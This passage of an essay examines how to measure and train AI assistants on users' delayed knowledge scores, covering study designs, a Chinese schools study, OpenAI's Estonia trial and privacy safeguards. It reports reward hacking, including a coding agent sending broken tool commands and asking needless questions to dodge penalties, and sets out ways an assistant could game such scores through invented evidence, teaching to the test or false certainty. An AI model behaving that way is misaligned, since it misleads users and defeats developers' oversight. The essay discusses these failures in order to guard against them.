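
In the GPT‑4o experiment, R was about 12.9 and W about 11.9 immediately after the conversation. With those values, an assistant that is right nine times in ten brings people about 10 points closer to the truth on average, while one that is right half the time barely helps. Even uncritical users can end up better informed, but nearly all of their benefit depends on the assistant's accuracy and would disappear if a later version were less reliable or were instructed to mislead.

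To estimate both quantities, a study needs a condition in which the assistant is wrong. It also needs both true and false target statements, so that the assistant sometimes argues for a true statement that people doubt. Finally, it needs transfer items to test whether people learned to judge for themselves.

For the rent law, a researcher could write eight statements about a fictional referendum, half of them true, and have the assistant argue for the wrong answer on two chosen at random for each person. Participants would agree beforehand to some deception, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Four weeks later, they would judge without help the eight statements and some new ones about another referendum, and then get the correct answers. A fictional law makes the delay easier to justify because nobody would cast a real vote based on a planted mistake. People may also care less about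 a fictional law and so be easier to persuade.

Such a study could need a large sample. With 814 people, Costello and colleagues estimated R − W to within about 2.6 points immediately after the conversation. If only 40 per cent of each effect remained after a month, as with the political opinions, the same relative precision would require about six times as many people, roughly 5,000, at the delayed test. If the effects lasted as well as those in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, about 800 would be enough. Testing each person on both right and wrong answers, as in the fictional referendum, should reduce either number, because people who are generally easy to persuade would then count equally towards R and W.

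## Following users for months, and what that does to their privacy

Most of the experiments so far tested the effects of a few conversations, but our voter may consult an assistant every week for years, and small gains or losses could add up. He may get used to taking the first answer without checking it. He may also cancel his local newspaper, which used to tell him about council decisions he would never have thought to ask about. A trial of one conversation misses these changes, so researchers who want to detect them follow a cohort, a fixed group of people measured repeatedly over months or years. If the assistant has replaced other sources, the voter will mostly lose knowledge of topics he never raised with it, so the tests have to cover those too.

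Longer studies have their own problems. People choose how much to use the assistant, and those who ask it about politics every day were probably already better informed. Developers also keep updating their models, so a year-long result averages over several versions. Taking a test is also practice, so someone who has taken twelve monthly quizzes no longer represents ordinary users.

Researchers can limit practice effects by testing a different random subset of the cohort each month. They can also record which version of the assistant each person used and give both groups each update at the same time. Self-selection is the hardest problem, and the best solutions involve some kind of random assignment.

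### Randomising months of use

The simplest design is randomised access, in which researchers give the assistant to a random half of the cohort. This is manageable for a single session, but over a year many people in the other half will use a free chatbot.

With randomised encouragement, people decide for themselves, but a random half get a nudge, such as a weekly reminder. Suppose the reminders raise the share of voters who use the assistant from 40 to 60 per cent, and the reminded group scores 1 point higher six months later. Then

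effect of use = difference in scores / difference in use = 1 / 0.20 = 5 points.

The 5 points apply only to people who used the assistant because of the reminders. The calculation assumes that the reminders didn't lead anyone to use the assistant less, and that they affected scores only by changing how people used it. The second assumption would be wrong if a reminder about the ballot sent some voters straight to the official guide. Dividing by 0.2 makes the standard error five times as large, so the study needs 25 times as many people as one in which everyone does as assigned.

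In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the assistant, but in random order, and the people still waiting serve as the comparison group. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes one in a course on mathematical proof, where 75 students got an AI support system earlier and 78 got it later. Earlier access raised homework scores by 2.56 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 4.94) but produced no detectable gain on the next exam. Participants may find this design fairer because everyone gets access in the end. But the comparison ends when the last group gets access, so measuring a two-year effect means making some people wait two years.

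### Comparing changes instead of scores

If a study isn't randomised, researchers can compare how much people's scores change. For example, a group of voters could take a test in January and another in July, with some of them starting to use an assistant in between.

| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using the assistant | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Never used it | 54 | 58 | +4 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is

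effect = (66 − 60) − (58 − 54) = 2 points.

The users scored 8 points higher than the other voters in July, but they had been 6 points ahead before they started using the assistant. Their scores rose by 6 points, while the other voters gained 4 without the assistant, perhaps from campaign news. The method accounts for both the initial gap and the general rise, leaving a difference of 2 points.

The estimate depends on parallel trends, which here means that the users would also have gained 4 points without the assistant. But they may have started using it because they had become interested in the election. If that interest alone would have raised their scores by 7 points, the assistant reduced their gain by a point.

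### Thirty months in Chinese schools

The largest study of this kind, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), analysed school records from a 30-month period for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. Only the 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12 had records for the whole period. In a June 2025 survey, the pupils reported whether they used generative AI and in which month they had started. About 80 per cent used it by then, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers compared the pupils who started in each month with pupils who never started.

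Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher and their time on each assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But their scores on unaided, closed-book monthly exams had dropped by 20 per cent. (Both percentages are relative to the average score of pupils who weren't using AI.) The drop in exam scores was 1.4 SD, which would take a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. The drop is this large partly because averaging each pupil's scores over seven to nine subjects reduces their spread. In mathematics alone it was 0.84 SD.

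Pupils' scores on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, fell more slowly. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24 per cent lower on the exam for senior high school and 18 per cent lower on the one for college. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the long-run harm. The evidence for this is weaker than for the monthly exams. Few pupils used AI before 2024, so the two-year figures come from an unusual minority, and since pupils sit an entrance exam only once, nobody can check whether their scores were already falling.

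The researchers could check for parallel trends in the monthly exams. In the ten months before pupils started using AI, their average scores were within about 0.2 per cent of those of pupils who never did, and the two moved together. This makes parallel trends more believable, but something else could still have changed in the month they started. For instance, pupils may start using AI when they get their own phone, and games on the phone might lower their scores. But hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so many pupils would have got a phone then without starting to use AI. If phones were the cause, their scores should have fallen too. Scores fell by more than 20 per cent over six months for only five pupils in the whole sample while they were not using AI. A common shock of that size is therefore unlikely, but smaller shocks could explain part of the loss.

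Pupils who never used AI did no worse in classes with many users, which suggests that AI use did not harm classmates. Scores fell by about 23 per cent on county-wide exams too, where every school used the same questions, so teachers could not have responded to falling scores by making those exams easier for their own pupils.

The starting dates are less reliable. Teachers told pupils to look up when they had registered with each AI tool, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the pupils did. A pupil who blamed AI for his falling marks might have named the month they began to fall, which would produce a sharp break at the reported date even if AI hadn't caused the decline. But homework time, which a computer system recorded, began to fall at the same point, so the dates are probably roughly right for most pupils.

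The loss is also surprisingly large, given that the time saved on homework was only 5 to 6 per cent of pupils' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, and that pupils probably handed other schoolwork to AI as well. They also point out that Bastani and colleagues found a similar loss of 17 per cent in their randomised trial in Turkey, but the corrected confidence interval for that exam result includes zero, so it offers limited support. AI use probably lowered these pupils' exam scores, but it is less certain that it lowered them by a fifth.

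Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 per cent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 per cent. This would be consistent with AI causing the loss, but pupils chose their own hours, and those who were giving up on school may have used it more.

AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay critical of AI in schools, quotes a Google researcher who argued from this that AI users do equally well or better after adjustment for study time. The essay rightly replies that this adjustment erases the study's main finding, because the lost study time is part of AI's effect, as it was for Barcaui's students. Strömberg told the essay's author that only four of the pupils who had used AI for more than five months spent over 65 minutes on their homework.

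The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in June 2025. Pupils and teachers may have adapted, or the tools may have changed. A single figure for the effect of AI on learning would average over these changes.

### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026, shortly before the Chinese results came out, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* reported that no long-term study had shown how generative AI affects learning. Axios was covering OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), which announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a system for tracking learners over time. OpenAI developed it with Stanford University and the University of Tartu in Estonia.

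| Part | What it does | Evidence about what people know later |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Make the model follow a particular teaching approach | None, since they change the assistant and measure nothing |
| Learning interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in chats and label features such as engagement and error correction | Very indirect |
| Learning quality graders | Score whether learners reached their goal and whether the chat followed good teaching principles | Indirect |
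| Longitudinal learning graders | Track how the same person's chats change, for example in persistence | Indirect |
| Standardised tests | Measure critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access | Direct for these general abilities, but not for the topics discussed |

Most of the suite therefore assesses the conversation. A learner can look persistent and engaged in a chat and still remember little of it a month later. Schools that have exam scores can add them, and these may be the most informative part.

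The suite also tracks recall, which OpenAI defines as how accurately a learner "can remember content from previous interactions". This comes closest to a delayed test of what a conversation taught. But if the questions and answers come from the chat, the measure has the same bias as any test written from a transcript, and it can't have a comparison group because nobody else had that chat.

OpenAI also wants to use the suite to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes". If it succeeds, what learners remember could influence how ChatGPT answers. OpenAI would also have a reason to prefer measures it can easily collect from chats over those that require a separate test.

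The suite grew out of a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students with questions and hints. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics in sessions of about 40 minutes. Some used one of two versions of study mode, and the others used sources such as Google and YouTube without AI summaries. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher, equivalent to 69 points instead of 60. In neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into their study time, they scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

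OpenAI compared all students by the group they were assigned to, which is the right analysis, but it described the results as early and gave no confidence intervals in the announcement. The students took each exam after studying for it and were not tested again later. OpenAI itself wrote that what matters is whether such gains last. Another trial, which OpenAI described in *Better answers, broader thinking* in August 2026, involved more than 1,000 students but assessed the quality of an assignment they did with ChatGPT's help.

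### The trial in Estonia

The suite's first large test is in Estonia, as part of a national programme called AI Leap. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, in late January 2026 pupils in grades 10 and 11 got a version of ChatGPT that asks them questions before helping. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, using chat logs, standardised tests and measures of motivation. The study covers just over 9,000 pupils, according to slides from TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation behind the programme. OpenAI announced a study of nearly 20,000, which is the number of pupils with access to the app.

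Since the programme covers nearly every upper secondary school in the country, the trial can't simply compare schools that have the app with schools that don't. It could compare versions of the app or different starting dates. Many pupils also hardly use the app. Of the 19,674 pupils the programme had invited by May 2026, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 (29 per cent of those invited) used it in a month. If the app raised scores by 0.2 SD among those users and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be about 0.06 SD. That is roughly the smallest effect that a trial with two groups of 4,500 could reliably detect without a baseline test, even if the researchers assigned pupils individually.

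In a survey of 182 pupils, average satisfaction was 3.07, below the target of 4.2. Some pupils said ordinary ChatGPT was better, while others liked that the app didn't give them the answer. The low rating suggests that many will go on using ordinary ChatGPT, in which case the trial will measure the difference between the app and a mixture of other tools. It doesn't mean that pupils are learning less, as the physics students at Harvard showed.

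No learning results had appeared by August 2026. TI-Hüpe planned to publish interim results in the 2026/27 school year and the main results in 2027/28. It also planned to add 38,000 pupils in 2026/27, including vocational school pupils, before the main results were due. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) had announced that expansion before the first pupils got the app.

OpenAI would benefit from a good result. It supplies the app, and The Innovator reported that Estonia was the first government to adopt ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities. The University of Tartu leads the trial, which gives some protection against bias, but its researchers also helped build the app, and all three partners developed the measurement suite. The Estonian government, which pays half the programme's costs, also has reasons to want the programme to succeed. Publishing the analysis plan in advance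 and giving outside researchers the data would make the results easier to trust.

### Why a delayed score is sensitive

A company can store a user's thumbs-up without keeping his name, but a delayed score requires someone to keep the transcript, a way to contact him and a code linking the two for weeks, then add his answers. If our voter takes part, his file will contain what he asked, what the assistant told him and what he believes a month later. Thousands of such files would give a political campaign a list of voters who had changed their minds and the arguments that had worked on them.

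A follow-up test can reveal as much about a user as the chat did. The questions in the studies above covered vaccines, infertility and election fraud. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or health. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that permits research with safeguards. A voter's answers to twenty questions about election rumours may well reveal a political opinion, even though knowing a fact, such as what a yes vote does, is not itself an opinion. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection also covers data that reveal such things indirectly.

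Participants can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing has to be as easy as consenting was. The researcher may then have to delete their data, although the GDPR allows exceptions when deletion would seriously impair the research. Withdrawals also add to attrition and can bias the result if people who did badly on the test are more likely to ask for deletion.

Children need more protection. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's agreement for children under 16, although countries can lower the limit to 13. At school, even older pupils may find it hard to say no to a teacher. Estonia had to change its law in December 2025 before schools could use AI apps in lessons, according to Apolitical. The contract also bars the companies from training their models on pupils' data. OpenAI could still improve the app by rewriting its instructions based on average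 results. In a risk assessment commissioned by AI Leap, the University of Tartu's ethics centre still lists data breaches among 12 risks and warns that schools may have too little control over the app to meet their legal duties.

Asking for consent also changes who is in the study. Suppose one user in ten agrees to take part, and the assistant raises scores by 5 points among those who agree and by 1 point among everyone else. A perfectly randomised trial of the volunteers would measure a gain of 5 points, but the average gain for all users is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points. Researchers can compare volunteers with other users on age or amount of use, but not on knowledge, because only the volunteers took the test.

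### Linking surveys to chats at OpenAI

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published joint research on ChatGPT and emotional well-being that linked people's chats to their survey answers in two ways. OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users and connected their answers to their use of ChatGPT. To protect their privacy, it had software label the conversations for signs of emotional attachment, so no employee had to read them. MIT ran a separate trial in which nearly 1,000 volunteers used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks and answered questionnaires about loneliness and dependence.

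The research shows that a company can link surveys to chats on a large scale, but the links don't establish cause. In both parts of the research, the heaviest users reported more dependence, but people chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Automatic labels would also be less useful for a test of knowledge. A researcher can't tell from a label such as "asked about a ballot measure" whether the voter wanted to know what the law covers or what a yes vote means, so she would need more detail from the voter to write the right questions.

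### Protecting people, and what it costs

The usual first step is pseudonymous linking, in which a random code replaces each person's name. A separate organisation, such as a university, can keep the list that matches codes to names and send out the invitations, so that the people who analyse the scores never see the list. But transcripts often contain names, employers or illnesses, and anyone who reads them may recognise the writer. Under the GDPR, the data also remain personal data for anyone who can access the list. Destroying the list after the last test protects people better, but then nobody can find a participant's data to delete it, or invite that participant to another test.

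On-device testing keeps the transcript on the user's phone. The phone picks suitable questions, marks the answers and sends back only the score. However, researchers can't check whether the questions fitted the conversation or the marking was right. For unusual topics, the phone would have to write the questions itself, without experts to check them. People who change phones drop out of the study.

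Aggregate reporting means publishing only group averages. This is easy to do, but two averages can reveal an individual's score. If 20 voters average 60, and the remaining 19 average 61 after one withdraws, the person who withdrew scored 20 × 60 − 19 × 61 = 41.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. A common method, the Laplace mechanism, draws the noise from a distribution whose spread depends on how much one person could change the result. If n people have scores between 0 and 100, replacing one person's score can move the average by at most 100/n. The noise then has

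standard deviation = √2 × 100 / (n × ε),

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting people more. When ε is 1, changing one person's score can make any published result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely.

With two groups of 400 voters whose scores have an SD of 20 points, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 1.41 points before any noise is added. With ε = 1, each average gets noise with an SD of 0.35 points, which raises the standard error of the difference to 1.50. The study would need about 11 per cent more people to restore the original precision. For a school class of 20, the noise would have an SD of 7 points and hide most effects.

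Each published result reveals a little more about the same people, so repeated results need more noise to keep the same total privacy. If researchers publish ten monthly averages and want a total ε of 1, they can give each month an ε of 0.1. The noise in each average then has an SD of 3.5 points, and the standard error of the monthly difference rises to 5.2. In a cohort study that reports every month, this noise could hide the changes the study was set up to find.

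The noise also protects people only from readers of the published averages, since the researchers still hold the real scores. If users don't trust the researchers either, each phone can add noise to its own score before sending it. With ε = 1, that noise has an SD of 141 points per person, so restoring a standard error of 1.41 would take about 20,000 people per group instead of 400. A company with millions of users could include that many people when comparing two versions of an assistant, but a single voter's score would be far too noisy to show whether his conversation had taught him anything.

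## Rewarding a model for the delayed score itself

Developers who used delayed tests as a reward would have to train on such noisy single scores. They might still want to, because training improves only what the reward measures. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) rewarded AI tutors for a simulated student's progress on a test right after a conversation about one problem. After training, the tutors asked the student to justify an answer more than twice as often, but they stopped setting independent work, which helps the student only after the conversation. A test a month later could reward such habits if six steps all work.

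| Step | What goes wrong | Best available reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Our voter asks about the rent law | Users who agree to a test differ from those who don't | Invite users at random and vary the payment |
| 2. Four weeks pass | He reads other things, and the developer replaces the model | Keep a comparison group and update the model less often |
| 3. He takes an unaided test | He drops out or looks up the answers | Pay for returning and include catch questions |
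| 4. The researcher scores it | The answer key has mistakes, and one score is mostly noise | Have experts check the key, and pool many scores |
| 5. The developer divides the credit among the replies | One number covers the whole conversation | Predict the score after each reply and reward the changes |
| 6. The developer updates the model | The model learns tricks that raise the score | Test it on questions that play no part in training |

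### What one score is worth

Suppose version A of an assistant leaves people 0.05 SD better informed than version B. If we pick one user of each at random, the user of version A will score higher about 51.4 per cent of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. With equal numbers of users, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the version is

(0.05 / 2)² ≈ 0.0006,

or about one part in 1,600. The rest comes from what people already knew, what they read afterwards and luck with the questions.

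By the sample-size formula given earlier, one reliable comparison requires about 12,500 tested conversations. If 70 per cent of users return for the test, that means starting with nearly 18,000. A single training update usually changes a model less than a new version does, so measuring its effect requires more conversations. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples both numbers.

Training doesn't need to settle every comparison, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out over many updates. A very large company might collect 10 million delayed scores, enough for about 800 comparisons of this precision, so noise alone doesn't rule the method out.

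The delay is harder to fix with money. Cursor, which makes an AI coding agent, trains it on users' reactions and can produce a new version every five hours. At that pace, a developer would produce about 134 versions between a conversation and the first scores from a four-week test. A developer who waited for each batch of scores before updating the model could update it about 13 times a year.

Old scores are still partly usable. The usual correction gives a conversation more weight if the current model is more likely than the old one to produce the same replies, and less weight if it is less likely. But the changes in likelihood multiply across replies, so if each of ten replies has become half as likely, the conversation counts for 1/1,024 of its original weight. Most old scores therefore soon become almost useless.

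Relying on outdated results can be worse than discarding them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to propose AI experiments from predictions of their results. At training step 16, the predictions agreed fairly well with the real results, at 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. By step 128, the proposals had changed so much that predictions made without fresh results tended to favour the worse ones, at −0.42. When the predictions were regularly updated with new results, the agreement stayed positive.

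### Which reply deserves the credit

Suppose our voter gets ten replies, and four weeks later he knows what a yes vote does. The fourth reply explained it, the seventh muddled it and the ninth cleared it up. If the developer rewards the whole conversation, all ten replies become more likely, including the seventh. Working out which actions led to a reward is called the credit-assignment problem, and it is already a problem for developers who get rewards immediately. Cursor reports that it is getting harder as a single reward comes to cover hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

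Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem for well-being in *Position* and count more accurate beliefs among the long-term outcomes that matter. They give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but several weeks of such answers can keep the person from facing the situation, even though no single reply looks wrong. As the delay grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

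Three kinds of signal could help, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to good outcomes, but researchers would have to show that the link holds before using it. The second comes from a model that predicts the eventual outcome from a partial conversation. The third comes from comparing whole conversations by how they turned out, which avoids dividing the credit among replies but requires data on people's outcomes over time.

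The prediction model addresses our voter's case most directly. Suppose it predicts his delayed score after each reply that mattered.

| | Predicted delayed score | Reward for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 50 | |
| After the explanation | 70 | +20 |
| After the muddled reply | 55 | −15 |
| After the correction | 72 | +17 |

The rewards add up to 22, the total predicted gain, so the assistant can't earn extra by confusing the user and then correcting the confusion. Anderson and colleagues caution that this kind of technique only helps divide the credit. Somebody still has to choose the outcome, and the predictions have to be accurate.

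### Few choices and many measurements

Learning from outcomes works best in vocabulary apps. An app records which word it showed, when, and whether the learner remembered it next time. In 2016, Settles and Meeder introduced half-life regression, which Duolingo, the language-learning company, used to model its learners' memory. It applies the exponential forgetting formula to each word:

chance of recall = 2^(−t/h),

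where t is the time since the last review and h is the word's half-life for that learner. The method estimates the half-life from past reviews, and a simple rule can then bring the word back when the chance falls below, say, 50 per cent.

Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, put retention into the reward itself. Their system, AI-Tutor, chooses which word a learner should study next, and its reward is

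(1 − chance of recall) + β × (half-life after − half-life before).

The first part rewards teaching something the learner doesn't know or has forgotten. The second, weighted by β, rewards making the memory last longer. Reviewing a word with a 50 per cent chance of recall earns 0.5, plus 3β if its half-life rises from seven days to ten. The system uses a predicted half-life, so it doesn't have to wait for the later test.

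The predictions came from 23 million study records of 33,700 people who used MaiMemo, a Chinese vocabulary app. That is about 700 records per learner, whereas a delayed test of a conversation yields one or two scores. In a simulated 28-day course of 1,000 words, the average exam score was 55.9 per cent with AI-Tutor and 22.4 per cent with the best earlier method. The share of learners who finished was 31.1 per cent with AI-Tutor, compared with 11.2 per cent. Removing the retention part of the reward lowered exam scores, but removing the part that allowed for dropout lowered them more.

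No real person studied with AI-Tutor in this evaluation. A second simulator, built in the same way from other learners' records, produced the exam scores, so any error common to both simulators would go unnoticed. The records also rely on learners' own reports that they could recall something.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real students in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. A random half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels. All the students had the same lectures and the same GPT‑4o chatbot. They took the final exam on paper, without AI, up to two weeks after the last module and about three months after the first.

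Among 770 students, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher after adjustment for background (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). Chung and colleagues reasonably excluded another 154 final-year students from this analysis because the algorithm started a month late for them. With those students included, the gain falls to 0.11 SD and is no longer significant. Students with the algorithm solved about as many problems as the others, but they spent more time and made more attempts, and the team attributes the gain to this.

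The exam showed that the algorithm worked, but the researchers didn't use exam scores to train it. The algorithm learned from practice data how fast students were likely to improve, and updated its estimate for each student based on how many serious attempts a problem took. The researchers set the reward at one point for a problem at the level they considered right for the student's estimated skill, minus a quarter of a point for each level above or below. They didn't train the chatbot. So the study is good evidence for adaptive practice, but it doesn't show that exam scores can be used to train what an assistant writes.

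Choosing among even a small set of options may take more data than a busy service provides. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm choose among 20 sets of instructions for an AI tutor that Dutch high-school students used in 13 subjects. The trial covered 656 conversations with 359 students. Even if the algorithm had handled all of them, each set of instructions would have been used in about 33 conversations, or two or three per subject. Many students skipped the exercises afterwards, so the team trained the algorithm on another model's rating of the conversation. When the algorithm used the instructions it estimated to be best, 19.1 per cent of conversations led to practice, compared with 19.6 per cent under the standard instructions.

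Training on real outcomes can improve free-form replies when those outcomes are plentiful and immediate. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor bases its agent's rewards on whether users keep the agent's edits and whether they send a dissatisfied message next. daily.dev reports that after this training, users kept edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages. The agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by sending its tools broken commands, and to put off risky edits by asking needless questions.

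The closest precedent for training on people's beliefs is the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They trained a reward model on changes of opinion measured immediately after each of 56,283 conversations. Using it to select replies made commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive, about a quarter of the gain in open-source models. Collecting the same number of delayed scores would cost about $580,000 at the Prolific rates used earlier, which a large developer could afford. But delayed scores would be noisier, and the model they measured would be a month old by the time they arrived.

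### Raising the score without informing anyone

A test measures whether a belief is right, not how the person came to hold it. An assistant that invents a statistic to convince our voter, correctly, that a "no" vote repeals the law gets the same reward as one that shows him the ballot text. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model made open-source models less accurate as it made them more persuasive, and scoring users against an answer key would penalize false conclusions but not false evidence for true ones. A developer can withhold the reward from any conversation that contains a false statement, however well the user scores.

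Macina and colleagues used such a condition, along with a penalty for giving away the solution. They tested the simulated student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, so giving away the solution no longer helped. Without the condition and the penalty, the student gained just as much, but the tutor still gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

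A developer should also measure how much the trained model shifts people's beliefs when it argues for a wrong answer. If training has increased that shift as much as the shift toward right answers, it has mostly made the model more persuasive.

Teaching to the test is harder to spot, because everything the assistant says can be true. Suppose the official guide makes ten points about the rent law and the quiz usually covers the same three. An assistant that explains all ten might leave users remembering 30 per cent of each. An assistant that drills only the usual three might leave them remembering 60 per cent of those and nothing of the rest. Its users would score twice as high on the quiz but remember only 18 per cent of the ten points overall. Drawing the questions at random from all ten points after the conversation removes the incentive to drill three. The developer should also keep some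 questions out of training, because if scores rise only on the rewarded questions, the assistant is probably teaching to the test.

Repetition probably raises scores too, and in moderation it is good teaching. But an assistant that states the answer five times wastes the user's time and can make its mistakes more believable. Macina and colleagues reduced the reward when the tutor's turns ran long. This is sensible if it leaves room for a proper explanation, but it doesn't stop an assistant from repeating the answer in later turns. An assistant that can send messages might also remind people of the answers the day before the test, so test dates should be random and hidden from the assistant.

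A model can also score well by steering people towards easy questions. Our voter might ask how the law treats new buildings and instead get a clear account of what yes and no votes mean. Recording his question before the conversation and testing him on it prevents this, especially if the comparison group includes people with similar questions. Conversations in which the assistant refused to answer have to count as well.

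Adjusting for difficulty is not enough if the assistant can choose the topic. Macina and colleagues divided the student's gain by the room for improvement, so a rise from 80 to 90 per cent counted as much as one from 20 to 60. That was harmless because the tutor couldn't choose the problem. An assistant that could choose would score highest by choosing topics people nearly knew already.

If the test counts only right answers, a model can also raise its reward by sounding certain, because users who trust it will follow it more often. The Brier score discourages this, but sometimes only weakly.

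| How often the assistant is right | Brier score if it conveys its real accuracy | Brier score if it always sounds certain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

For an assistant that is right nine times in ten, the penalty for false certainty is 0.01, which would be hard to detect in noisy scores, so the test needs many questions that the assistant often gets wrong.

### Who writes the answer key

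A mistake in an ordinary quiz's answer key lowers a few people's scores, but the same mistake in a reward trains the assistant to convince all its users of the wrong answer. The BallotBot quiz marked one side's argument about the minimum wage as the correct answer, and a model trained on that question would have learned to teach voters that side's case. Whoever controls the answer key, whether a company or a government, gains influence over what millions of people believe.

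The safest course is to reward only answers that people on both sides can check in a document, such as what a yes vote does. Experts with different politics could write the questions, drop those they disagree on and publish the rest after use. This would leave out the rent law's effect on new building, which may be what our voter most wants to know. I would accept that loss, since an assistant can still discuss that effect without being trained to give a particular answer.

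Users may object even when the answer key is right. Someone who asks what a yes vote does presumably wants a true answer but may not want a company to experiment with ways of making them believe it. Anderson and colleagues propose a separate mode that users can choose and overrule, with a public statement of what it aims for. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. They would use follow-up surveys first for evaluation, and for training only once researchers had validated them. They answer the objection that such surveys are noisy and intrusive by arguing that engagement, the usual alternative, also shapes people's lives and gets less scrutiny.

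### Uses that need fewer people

A developer can use delayed scores without training on them. A release check asks whether a new version leaves people worse informed than the current one by more than some tolerable margin. If the versions are really equal, an 80 per cent chance of passing requires

n per group = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² / margin² ≈ 12.4 / margin².

The costs below assume Prolific's academic rates, 70 per cent of people returning and no baseline test.

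| Use | Returning people per group | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a loss of more than 0.2 SD | 310 | $6,400 |
| Rule out a loss of more than 0.1 SD | 1,240 | $25,500 |
| Detect a difference of 0.1 SD between two versions or prompts | 1,570 | $32,300 |
| Detect a difference of 0.05 SD | 6,270 | $129,000 |
| Make 100 comparisons at 0.05 SD, as a rough stand-in for training | 627,000 | $12.9 million |

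Choosing between two finished versions is easier than proving that one is better. Suppose the developer picks the version with the higher average score, and the true difference is 0.05 SD. With 390 people per group, the developer has a 76 per cent chance of picking the better version, and with 1,570 the chance is 92 per cent. A wrong choice would lower the average score by only 0.05 SD.

Some versions differ by more than that. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, when measured right after the conversation, the March 2025 version of GPT‑4o had moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Most of that difference would probably have faded after a month.

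A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, is a good candidate for a delayed test because it is easy to change and can stay in use after a model update. Chung and colleagues randomly gave their chatbot one of three teaching styles and found no detectable difference in exam scores. With about 257 students per style, however, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 SD or more. The comparison needed no extra students, since the team randomised the style and the order of problems in the same trial. A prompt that works with one model may not work with the next, so the developer would have to repeat the test after a major update.

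With today's numbers, a developer could comfortably check a release for large losses and compare prompts that differ a lot. A large company could also test for differences of 0.05 SD a few times a year. Training a general assistant directly on delayed scores is not yet practical, mainly because the model changes faster than the scores arrive and because there are so many ways to raise the scores without leaving users better informed.

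A version that leaves people 0.05 SD worse informed than the previous version did would pass the $6,400 release check nearly 60 per cent of the time. Four such versions in a row would add up to a loss of 0.2 SD, so developers should also compare each new version with something that stays the same, such as a fixed text on the topic.

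## Rewarding a model for something that predicts the delayed score

Training on delayed scores is difficult in large part because the model changes many times before our voter takes his test. A developer could train instead on a substitute that is available the same day. One option is an early predictor, a signal from the conversation or soon after it that tends to go with a high score later. Another is a simulation of the user or of what happens to him afterwards. These substitutes are inexpensive, but training on them helps only as long as their predictions are right.

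### Combining early signals into one prediction

Economists face the same delay when they want to know what a training programme does for people's employment over a decade. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one, using two sets of data. The first contains people's early signals and late outcomes, and needs no experiment. The second comes from an experiment that has recorded only the early signals so far. The surrogate index is

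index = average late outcome among people with the same early signals and background.

The researcher learns the index from the first set, calculates it for everyone in the second, and compares the treated and untreated groups. For instance, a developer might find in past delayed tests that

predicted delayed score = 10 + 0.5 × score straight after.

If a new version of the assistant raises scores by 8 points immediately after the conversation, the index predicts that it will raise them by 4 points a month later.

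Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records. They set aside the late outcomes from one site, Riverside, and learned the index from three other sites. With six quarters of early data, the index gave an estimate close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment. The estimate's standard error was 35 per cent smaller than the direct estimate's, because the index leaves out variation in later outcomes that the early signals don't explain.

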